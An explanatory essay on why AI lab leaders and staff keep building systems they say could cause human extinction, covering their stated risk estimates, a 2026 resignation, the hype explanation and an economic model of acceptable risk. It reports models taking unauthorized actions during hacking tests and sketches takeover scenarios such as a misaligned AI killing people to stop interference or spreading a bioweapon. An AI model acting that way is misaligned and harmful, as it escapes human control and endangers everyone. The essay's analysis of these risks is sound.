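# Why the people who run and staff AI labs build what they say could kill them

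## The puzzle and the four premises behind it

Some of the people who run and staff the largest AI companies say that the systems they are building could kill every human being, themselves included, yet they keep building them. This became a widespread public argument in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, resigned with a post on X accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post drew more than 110 million views. The argument grew when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans. Sam Schechner, whose explainer for the Wall Street Journal also ran as Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, wrote that many people were now asking how that could happen and why anyone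 who sees AI as a real and growing threat would build it.

### What the builders say they fear

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta, that trains the most capable general AI systems. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the field's stated aim is superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. He added that nobody knows how to build one safely.

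Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe. This definition could include the futures Schechner mentions, in which people survive as something like pets or gradually hand over control until they can no longer steer their own affairs. Researchers who give a figure for "p(doom)", their probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster, may or may not be counting such outcomes. The puzzle concerns only deaths, particularly those of the builders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", but he could put the chance that AI kills him a good deal lower.

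People at the labs worry most about misalignment, the field's word for an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, explained in a thread he wrote in a personal capacity that developers cannot program a modern AI to behave as they would like. If a misaligned system became far more capable than its makers, it might kill people deliberately, to stop them interfering, or in passing. The blogger Sean Goedecke compares the second case to a road crew paving over an anthill. In two scenarios Schechner reports from researchers, a system secretly spreads a bioweapon and later sets it off with a chemical spray, or tricks two nuclear powers into war. The worry about speed comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more powerful models with no human in the loop, perhaps faster than people can check the results. Misuse could also kill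 the builders, if someone used a capable AI to design a virus.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers talk of an unstoppable takeover overblown, and according to TVW he fears centralized control of AI more. The puzzle remains even if he is right, because it is about why people build something they believe could kill them.

### The argument

Take anyone who runs or works at a frontier lab and suppose four things about them:

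1. Belief: they think the work may kill them.
2. Preference: they would rather live than have what the work brings.
3. Effect: their going on raises the risk enough to matter.
4. Rationality: they act on what they believe and want.

If all four premises are true of a researcher, she thinks that the work may kill her and that stopping would noticeably lower the chance. Nothing the work offers is worth that extra risk to her. Since she acts on what she believes and wants, she stops. So if a researcher has not stopped, at least one of the premises is false of her, and a different one may be false of her colleague or her chief executive.

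Preference looks the hardest to doubt. One commenter on an online forum argued that money alone could not explain the behaviour of Amodei or Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Both men have families, the commenter pointed out, and if the worst happened, "these guys would die the same deaths as the rest of us", whatever their wealth. The commenter concluded that most people at the labs must really expect to be fine, which accepts the premise about preference and rejects the one about belief.

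The preference premise is ambiguous. If it compares two certainties, living without what the work brings or getting it and dying, it is true of almost everyone but proves almost nothing. People who would much rather live than see the sea still drive to the coast, knowing that the drive could kill them. For the argument to work, the premise has to mean that what the work brings is not worth the added chance of death, at the odds the person believes in. That is much easier to deny, particularly for someone who expects the work to bring a great deal. Amodei, for example, promises a world without poverty or disease, according to a syndicated article on NDTV.

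The effect that matters is the marginal effect, which is the probability of disaster if this person or firm goes on, minus the probability if it stops. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 20 per cent and her own marginal effect at close to zero. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sketches an OpenAI employee who reasons that without her, OpenAI would probably destroy the world anyway, and that without OpenAI, Google would. A researcher who is good at safety work could even have a negative marginal effect.

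One could also dispute the observation that the builders have not stopped. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorized actions by their models during tests of hacking ability. But she also reported that OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one on 28 August. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, wrote that more than 1,000 people, including Amodei and senior OpenAI researchers, signed a July open letter about the danger of AI development outrunning human control. He observed that most of the people who write and sign such statements then go back to work and build more powerful AI. The pauses are evidence that fear has some effect on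 what the labs do, but the labs are still far from stopping.

### The company version

A similar puzzle arises for companies, though they have no lives or families to lose. A company's shares have value because living customers will pay it and living owners can spend the profits. Human extinction would leave neither, so the company would be worth nothing. A company that seeks profit should therefore avoid human extinction for the same reason it avoids any other ruin, even if nobody inside it cares about humanity.

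Anthropic, for example, sold shares to the public in November 2026 after warning in its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before a listing, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also wrote that there could be "no assurance" that its efforts to reduce the danger would succeed (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). Investors still bought the shares, and the company ended its first trading day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) put the combined stakes of Amodei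 and his six co-founders at nearly $150 billion at the offer price, all of which extinction would wipe out. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a satire published two months before the listing, describes an imaginary AI company that invites investors to work out the "terminal value" of its assets, then hastily withdraws the word.

A prospectus reveals little about what a company's managers believe. Firms going public routinely list many risks, as Jay Ritter, who studies such offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Madison Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, judged that no other company in modern history had gone to such existential extremes, so Anthropic's warning is more than routine. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that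 the company had played the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly while resting its core business plan on recursive self-improvement. The filing is better evidence for the narrower point that Anthropic asked investors for money to advance AI capabilities while telling them that those capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. David Hsu of the Wharton School made much the same observation to CBS News.

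On the day of the listing, Amodei answered that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). If the company keeps that promise, its managers can deny the effect premise. Mowshowitz, however, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that most of its proposals for pacing AI development have to apply across the industry.

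The puzzle needs a separate answer for companies. A firm can keep doing something that few of its people would choose, and theories of the firm give reasons why its owners may not count extinction as a loss the way a person would.

### Harms of other kinds

People often compare AI labs to polluters or tobacco companies. RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, did so in October 2026. He said that tobacco companies lied about lung cancer, oil companies lied about the climate, and part of the AI industry now calls AI's risks fake. The comparison may be fair for those who dismiss the danger, but it does little to explain why people build what they say could kill them. A factory owner who pollutes a river can live upstream, so selfishness is enough to explain his conduct. Selfishness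 makes the AI case more puzzling, because a selfish person has an excellent reason not to build something that will kill them.

Mountaineers knowingly risk their own lives for something they value, but a climber's death leaves her children and the rest of the world alive, whereas an AI builder who believes the warnings is risking everyone's life. Max Valier, the Austrian rocket pioneer killed in 1930 when his experimental engine exploded, is closer to the climber. *Making Sense of the Death Race* places him in a line of inventors who harmed themselves with their own work, along with Thomas Midgley, who got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. Midgley's case doesn't pose the same puzzle, because he denied the danger and so the belief premise was false of him. The essay concedes that the AI labs are harder to explain, since many of their executives say openly that the danger exists.

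Lab staff also run the smaller risk of automating their own jobs. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research. An engineer can sensibly accept that risk. The share sale made thousands of Anthropic employees millionaires, according to Gulf News, and someone with a few million dollars may not much mind losing a job. Money can't compensate people for their own deaths, so the same reasoning doesn't explain why they accept the risk of being killed.

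### Two hasty conclusions

To an outsider the odds sound absurd. Axios imagined Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. *Making Sense of the Death Race* notes that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years; a 10 per cent risk is ten thousand times that. When people quote such odds about their own work and then carry on, listeners tend to decide either that the danger is not real or that the speaker has gone mad. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* similarly says that continuing to build something one expects might end humanity is "capitalist nihilism", unless the whole thing is "now-routine fraud", and adds that it may be both.

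People who think the danger is not real usually have a theory of why the builders talk it up. The philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, sees a scare tactic that the present companies use to get governments to pass regulations that keep out new competitors. David Sacks, an AI investor who advises President Trump informally, has made a similar charge against Anthropic, and Schechner reports that others suspect a marketing ploy. This reasoning combines two inferences. The first is that the builders do not believe in the danger, since they go on building, and it holds only if the premises about preference, effect and rationality are all secure. The second is that the danger is not real, since the builders do not believe in it. Private disbelief among experts would be some evidence for that, but the builders are neither the only people who worry about the danger nor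 the first. David Krueger, a longtime researcher in the field, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that these concerns go back decades, to well before OpenAI or Anthropic existed (openparliament.ca).

Thompson nearly concludes the opposite. He imagines an intelligent species in the far future reading the labs' essays and open letters and deciding that the writers were "delusional", convinced that they had no choice but to build what they feared. They may be deluded, but calling them irrational assumes that they believe the warnings, that what they hope to gain is not worth the risk to them, and that their stopping would make a difference. If a researcher is right that a rival would do the same work a few months later with less care, staying may be rational.

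Both conclusions overlook the middle premises, where most of the builders' own explanations fall. Marks attributes the labs' persistence to commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing less responsible developers. The NDTV article gives three reasons: the benefits may be worth the risk, nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building some, and each company expects the others to get there anyway. The first reason is an objection to the premise about preference, and the other two are objections to the premise about effect. Whether those two are true depends on facts about the technology and rivals, which studying the builders' psychology won't reveal.

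### Which premise gives way

People who doubt the builders' sincerity reject the belief premise. So do those who suspect that the builders' belief is sincere but shallow, and that they can defend it in conversation without expecting the danger to reach them. Motivated reasoning, which is reaching a belief partly because it is pleasant or profitable to hold, tends to undermine the same premise, since it leaves a person with a lower estimate of the danger than the evidence warrants. If the person keeps the alarming estimate and only argues away its bearing on their own job, the rationality premise fails instead.

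The premise about preference can fail in several ways. Someone may think the possible gain is worth the risk at the odds they believe in, or care so little about what happens in ten years that dying then hardly matters to them compared with the present. Others may want something more than they want to survive. In the company version of the puzzle, limited liability has a similar effect. Owners can lose no more than they invested, so as owners they would lose as much from extinction as from bankruptcy.

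The race between labs is an argument against the premise of effect, because a lab that expects another to continue will think that its own stopping would change little. Sunk cost is an argument against the premise of rationality, because people let money, time and reputation they can't recover influence whether they continue, even though they should ignore them.

Selection, meaning who founds a lab, who joins and who leaves, explains how people who are exceptions to the four premises come to be in charge. Someone for whom all four are true resigns or never applies, and the company hires someone else. Selection does not by itself contradict any of the premises.

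## Do lab leaders and staff believe that AI could kill them?

A researcher who puts the chance that AI kills her at 10 per cent still expects to live, so she can plan a wedding or talk about the 2040s without contradicting herself. But 10 per cent within a decade is several times the chance that a healthy thirty-year-old dies of any other cause in that time. Odds like these are enough to make it puzzling that lab leaders and staff build AI, provided that the people who quote them mean it.

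### What the leaders have said

In February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* quotes his reasoning that an engineered virus was more certain to come but unlikely to kill everyone. That summer he said that AI would "probably, most likely, lead to the end of the world", but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. In January 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us", according to ControlAI, a campaign group that collects such remarks. In October 2025 he answered "Yes" when asked whether he still thought superintelligence was the greatest threat to mankind's existence.

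*the ai doomers are getting doomier* (2025) recounts that in May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement along with hundreds of others. The statement called the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Neither the statement nor Altman's ranking gives a probability. Someone could sincerely rank AI first among the threats to humanity and still put the chance of extinction from it at one in a thousand.

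Other statements contain figures, but for different events. The first four below are from ControlAI's collection, and the last is from a post that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reproduced.

| Speaker | Date | Figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | June 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction within about a year of something like human-level AI |
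| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023 | 10 to 25 per cent | Something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2025 | 10 to 20 per cent | Robots annihilating humanity, within five to ten years |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25 per cent | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10 per cent | AI killing all humans within ten years |

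Only Musk's and Hubinger's figures are plainly about everyone dying by a certain date. Legg's depends on human-level AI arriving first. In January 2025 he gave that a 50 per cent chance within three years. If he still held his 2011 range, which he may well not, the chance of extinction by about the start of 2029 would be roughly 2.5 to 25 per cent. Amodei's wording includes disasters that most people would survive, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* counted his 10 to 25 per cent among the makers' odds that AI "wipes away our species", and many readers will know the number only as a chance of extinction.

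In June 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but was optimistic, because he expects humanity to unite against the danger if it grows. His optimism is about the risk that remains after people respond, while some of his peers may be giving estimates that assume nobody does.

These figures are subjective estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak about its dangers, said that anyone giving such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. People also adjust what they say out of deference to others. Hinton usually quotes 10 to 20 per cent, but in June 2024 he said that he actually thought the risk was more than 50 per cent and didn't say so because other people thought it lower. The figures are better evidence that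 the speakers take the possibility seriously than of how likely they think it is.

### The resignation of 8 September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician little known outside the labs, announced on X on Tuesday 8 September that he had resigned. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which developers feed a model huge amounts of text, images and code. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it may kill everyone before the decade is out, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

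Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. In a thread that NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes at length, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalised" the stakes. People at Anthropic, he said, understood the stakes well but believed that no one else would act responsibly and that they had to get there first.

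Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could wipe out humanity. His own estimate of the risk was above 10 per cent within ten years. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising models that may surpass their supervisors, added that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps in the next few years. He wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

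All this was about future systems. Hubinger called the risk from present models low, and Coxon told CNN that there was currently no risk of extinction. But Coxon thought this could change soon. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that he told the Wall Street Journal things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic spoke of the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity".

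People well above Coxon's rank then said similar things. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its foundation's board that week, wrote that if anyone built superintelligence without better alignment methods, he would expect a permanent loss of control, and that most people could then die. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written the same month that extreme caution was needed, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, as Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reported. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime critic of the industry, said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI killed all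 humans.

The episode is strong evidence of what a few people believe and weaker evidence about the rest. Hubinger gave his own view under his own name, at some risk to his employer. But when he wrote "we", and when Marks described what developers in general think, they were passing on impressions of their colleagues, and both work at Anthropic, the lab with the most cautious reputation. Marks's remark about seniority may be true of Anthropic because of who founded it, so it would be rash to assume it also holds at Meta.

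### The hype explanation

Many commentators think the warnings serve the companies' interests. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making. He begins at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where cigarette executives agreed to ask for more research rather than fight the findings about smoking directly. Other industries copied them. He argues that AI executives talk about enormous future harms instead of casting doubt on present ones, a new method that even the nuclear industry never tried.

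His main evidence comes from 2023. That March, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and Kayser-Bril observes that none of them kept to it. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, which the companies considered a threat to their profits, and were mostly discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement's wording and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that the companies had designed in the United States. Within months she was pushing to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that anyone planned this at a secret meeting. He thinks the executives more likely saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

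A second version of this suspicion is that the warnings help sell AI. Brian Merchant, quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, wrote that scaring customers is no problem when "what you're selling is the fearsome power that your service promises". Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) interprets the insiders' warnings as a claim that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. A third version is that the companies want regulation that only a large incumbent could comply with.

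Most of these writers' arguments hold even if the warnings are sincere. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published by The Intercept, Lennard (2026) expressly sets aside what the executives believe. She objects that talk of extinction is a "highly convenient" way to avoid the harms AI already does, and that it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the warnings can double as advertising. A surgeon who truthfully tells a patient that an operation is dangerous may also impress him. The premise that people at the labs believe AI could kill them would be false only if the companies had invented the fear or did not share it.

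### How well the hype explanation holds up

The dates count against the stronger claim. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) points to a 62-page record of a discussion in October 2013 between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and others about the danger from superintelligence. Amodei did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Four years later, as an OpenAI employee, he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who showed executives a plan for avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race by forming a coalition of labs. The presentation was internal, so it is unlikely to have been advertising. Altman's early remarks are weaker evidence, because he made them in the year he co-founded OpenAI, when a reputation for worrying about AI could already attract donors. Legg's remarks don't help, because he made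 them the year after he co-founded DeepMind.

Researchers with less to gain also worry. Alexander cites a survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, and says most of them were academics with no company affiliation. Grace and colleagues carried out the survey in 2024, and AI Impacts, a research group, published it in September 2026. More than half of the respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

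The survey offers a useful comparison because, if fear were mainly a sales technique, it should be rare among people with nothing to sell. The comparison is rough, since Hubinger's 10 per cent is for everyone dying within ten years, a narrower event than the survey asked about, and he may therefore be much more worried than the typical respondent. People who fear AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about it, and academics' grants and reputations benefit when their field seems important. Even so, the worry is common enough outside the companies that they are very unlikely to have invented it.

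If talk of extinction sold AI, we would expect other technology executives to have used it too. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* reviewed statements made by the heads of the most valuable technology firms up to late 2024 and found that only Musk had called AI an existential risk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2024 that nothing his field would be working on in the next year came near such risks. Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. These remarks suggest that several people who were spending heavily on AI did not believe it could kill them, so their decision to build it needs no special explanation.

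Obsolete also reports that Altman and Amodei became more optimistic as their companies grew. Altman did not bring up extinction when he testified to Congress in 2023, and told an interviewer later that year that he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". Amodei published a long essay in 2024 on how well things could go. This seems to count against the hype explanation, which predicts more alarm as more money comes within reach. But a cynic could argue that founders stress the danger while they need idealistic donors and recruits, then stop once they need customers. Neither explanation fully fits the return of the warnings in 2026.

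Coxon reports that executives are more frightened in private than in public, whereas a marketing campaign should produce the opposite. This is hearsay from a man arguing for a slowdown, but others have reported something similar. Axios' journalists had been talking for months with dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded "increasingly spooked". An employee at one lab told Obsolete of discussing the matter "in very private settings" with basically everyone relevant, and finding that it was usually "quite a genuine concern". People can perform for their colleagues too, especially in a circle where worrying about AI is a sign of seriousness, but the hype explanation is that they are performing for customers.

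Some of the people giving these warnings have given up or risked money. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, though he keeps his OpenAI shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million, Alexander writes. Because both men left, their choices are poor evidence of what the people who stay believe.

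The warnings of September 2026 also did not clearly benefit Anthropic. AI shares fell in the days afterwards, as Lennard acknowledges, and David Sacks demanded that Anthropic pause its planned share sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. An executive planning a publicity stunt shortly before a share sale would be unlikely to have wanted either.

The hype explanation survives only as an account of how companies use the fear. It can explain why executives ask for some rules and fight others. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which Obsolete describes as the first real attempt at binding safety rules in the United States. Their opposition is easier to explain if they want rules that suit incumbents than if they welcome regulation in general. The account may also explain why legislators spent time on extinction that they might have spent on deepfakes.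 Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* goes further and suggests that the industry promoted the myth of its own terrible genius so well that it now believes it. On that view, hype explains where a sincere belief came from, and the premise that lab leaders and staff believe AI could kill them is still true.

### Saying, betting and expecting

People use "belief" for at least three things. A person can say that AI may kill everyone. She can be willing to risk something on it, such as her savings. Or she can expect it the way she expects traffic when she steps off a kerb, so that it affects what she does and feels without her having to reason about it. These usually go together for familiar dangers, but when nobody has experienced the danger, a person can have one without the others. The evidence so far is mostly about what people say.

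Bets meant to test whether someone believes AI could cause human extinction usually pay the believer first, because nobody could collect winnings afterwards. Suppose a sceptic gives her $1,000 today, and she repays a larger sum in ten years if humanity still exists. If she puts the chance of extinction at *p*, she expects to repay only (1 − *p*) times the agreed sum, so ignoring ordinary interest, she breaks even at $1,000 ÷ (1 − *p*). With *p* at 10 per cent, this is about $1,111, or roughly 1 per cent a year. A believer at Hubinger's odds should therefore accept a slightly higher interest rate than her sceptical colleague would, and otherwise handle her money much as he does. At 50 per cent, she would agree to repay $2,000, or about 7 per cent a year, and the difference in how she handles money might become noticeable. Most of the odds that lab staff quote are therefore too low to show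 up clearly in a bet, even if the staff are sincere.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that most people who say AI could kill them actually expect it to. *Making Sense of the Death Race* distinguishes what people say in public, what they tell themselves, and what they actually anticipate happening to them. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that many engineers and chief executives find the arguments compelling in the abstract but have never pictured the outcome, with their friends and their friends' children dead. In 2015, they write, the danger was "just an exciting-sounding story" that nobody these people knew believed, and telling it earned respect.

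Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Altman's line about the great companies. They say it shows what the economist Bryan Caplan calls a "missing mood", the absence of a feeling that someone who took a view seriously should have. Someone who thinks that AI will probably end the world should show grief, horror or a desperate wish to prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares see none of these in Altman's line, and they suspect that people who say such things mainly want to sound visionary and unworried. They say much the same of Amodei, whom they describe as smiling while he explains that there is a 75 to 90 per cent chance of everything going fine.

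The feeling might also be absent for a more general reason. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. The extinction of humanity includes the death of one's own child, yet people who would be horrified to hear that their child had cancer can "discuss the extinction of humanity with perfect calm". If he is right, the staff of AI labs could lack the feeling without being unusually shallow, because people ordinarily fail to respond to very large numbers.

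A calm manner is weak evidence of what any particular person believes. Soldiers and oncologists know that death is real and still talk about it calmly, and a chief executive who wept in interviews would soon lose the job. One joke from 2015 is also weak evidence of what its author believes eleven years later, now that the technology is no longer hypothetical. Yudkowsky and Soares present the idea as a guess. Coxon's description of OpenAI gives it some support, since he thought many people there had not taken in the stakes. His description of Anthropic counts against it, as do the frightened private conversations.

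The evidence therefore suggests that a good number of people at AI labs, especially Anthropic, sincerely believe there is a real chance that AI could kill them. Whether they feel that danger is much less certain. This matters for the rest of the puzzle because someone who doesn't feel a risk can still take it into account, but may find it easy to ignore when it is inconvenient.

### What conduct could reveal

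Working at an AI lab reveals little about whether someone fears AI, though it is the best-documented of the life choices that people often propose as a test of the builders' beliefs. Coxon had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and worried about its subject while he was at OpenAI. A friend tried to talk him out of working on pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world. He stayed, assuming that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one ever became necessary. An observer in 2024 would have wrongly concluded from his job that he wasn't worried.

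Personal risk-taking is similarly weak evidence of what someone believes. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, disputed the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and he smoked. *Making Sense of the Death Race* asks whether he knew on some level that his argument was bad. His smoking suggests that he believed what he said, but smokers who fully accept the evidence also keep smoking.

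Pension saving would be a better test of what people believe if they put the odds of being killed by AI higher. Someone who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of killing her within the decade still has a 90 per cent chance of needing the money, so she should save nearly as much as before. Not saving wouldn't prove that she expects to die either, because many people in the field hope that AI will make everyone rich, which is an equally good reason not to save.

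Whether people at the labs have children is also a poor test of whether they believe AI could kill them. Through most of history, parents knew that a child might well die young, and had children anyway. A couple at a lab might think a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe is terrible, but that life is still worth giving to a child at those odds. They might also have had their children years before they came to believe AI was dangerous.

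A shelter protects against riots, fallout and some epidemics, but it would be of little use against a superintelligence that wanted the occupant dead. An executive who builds a shelter is therefore probably afraid of something else, and an executive who agrees with Yudkowsky has no reason to build one.

Spending on health could be evidence for or against a researcher's belief that AI might kill her. If she were certain that it would, she might see little reason to protect her long-term health. But if she gives AI a 25 per cent chance of killing her, and a good chance of curing most diseases if it does not, she has more reason than most people to eat well and exercise so that she stays alive for the next ten years.

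## When a gamble with one's own life can pay

A patient can sensibly choose an operation that kills one patient in five if leaving the disease untreated would be worse. A researcher who believes that AI could kill her may want to build it for the same kind of reason, in which case the preference premise does not apply to her. Working out how large the benefit would have to be is partly a matter of arithmetic.

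### Break-even risk

A person's break-even risk is the highest chance of death at which a gamble is still worth taking by her own values. Count being dead as zero. Let *L* be the value to her of the rest of her life as it stands, and *W* the value of the life she would have if the gamble came off. If *p* is the chance of death, she should accept when

(1 − *p*) × *W* > *L*, or in other words when *p* < 1 − *L*/*W*.

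If the new life would be worth twice the old one, she breaks even at a 50 per cent risk of death. To justify a 10 per cent risk, the new life has to be worth only 11 per cent more than the old, and to justify 25 per cent, a third more. These improvements may be larger than they sound, because "worth" here is measured by the risk of death she would accept, and by that measure twice the money may add very little to a life.

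She should compare the break-even figure with the risk her own work adds, not with the total risk. If she thinks her work adds only a thousandth of a percentage point, an ordinary salary would compensate her for it. The economists and philosophers who have done these calculations mostly imagine someone who decides for the whole world. That is the right case for testing the preference premise, because it assumes that stopping would make a difference.

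### What money can buy

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated how much extinction risk a society should accept for the sake of economic growth. In his simplest model, society decides only how long to run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of killing everybody. After *T* years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(*gT*), and the chance that anyone is still alive is e^(−*δT*).

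To compare the two, Jones needs a dollar value for life. Saving a 40-year-old, who might live another 40 years, is typically valued at $10 million in America, or $250,000 for each year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, a ratio we can call *v*. Running the AI for one more year brings an expected loss of life worth *δ* × *v* and a gain of *g*, both as shares of consumption, so it is worth continuing until *v* reaches *g*/*δ*.

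Jones tries a *g* of 10 per cent, five times the usual American growth rate, and a *δ* of 1 per cent, a figure he calls "completely made up". At the start, the risk from another year of using the AI is as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, while the growth adds 10 per cent. But *v* rises as people get richer, because extra consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose by dying. They should stop using the AI when *v* reaches 10, because the loss then equals the gain. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure by relative risk aversion.

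If relative risk aversion is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Then *v* is 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown, and it reaches 10 only when consumption is e⁴, or about 55, times its current level. That takes 40 years of use, over which the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

If relative risk aversion is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much satisfaction as the one before, and satisfaction has a ceiling. *v* is then seven times the growth factor, minus 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 per cent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 per cent risk. If relative risk aversion is 3, the AI should run for 2.4 years, at a risk of 2 per cent. And if *δ* is 2 per cent instead of 1, the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12 per cent of consumption,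 while the gain is only 10 per cent, so nobody should switch the AI on.

The one-in-three figure is therefore fragile, and there is reason to distrust the log utility it assumes. Jones shows that under log utility, a society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited consumption. He finds this "unappealing" and points out that a large literature in economics assumes risk aversion above 1.

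Jones notes that rich people should accept less risk for money than poor people do, and his formulas can be used to calculate how much less. Take someone with a risk aversion of 2 who spends $400,000 a year, ten times the average. Her *v* is 69, so she should run an AI that offered her 10 per cent growth only if the yearly extinction risk were below about 0.15 per cent. For a one-time offer of unlimited money, her break-even risk would be 1.4 per cent, because she already has nearly 99 per cent of all the satisfaction that consumption can give. For someone who spends $4 million a year, it would be 0.14 per cent. Even with log utility, a person who already spends $2.2 million a year starts with a *v* of 10, so at Jones's original numbers she should not run the AI for even a year.

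Anthropic's founders are already very rich. If they feel about risk roughly as economists assume most people do, more money would not be worth a 10 per cent chance of death to them, or even a 1 per cent chance. The prospect of getting richer therefore explains little by itself about why people who are already rich keep building something they think could kill them.

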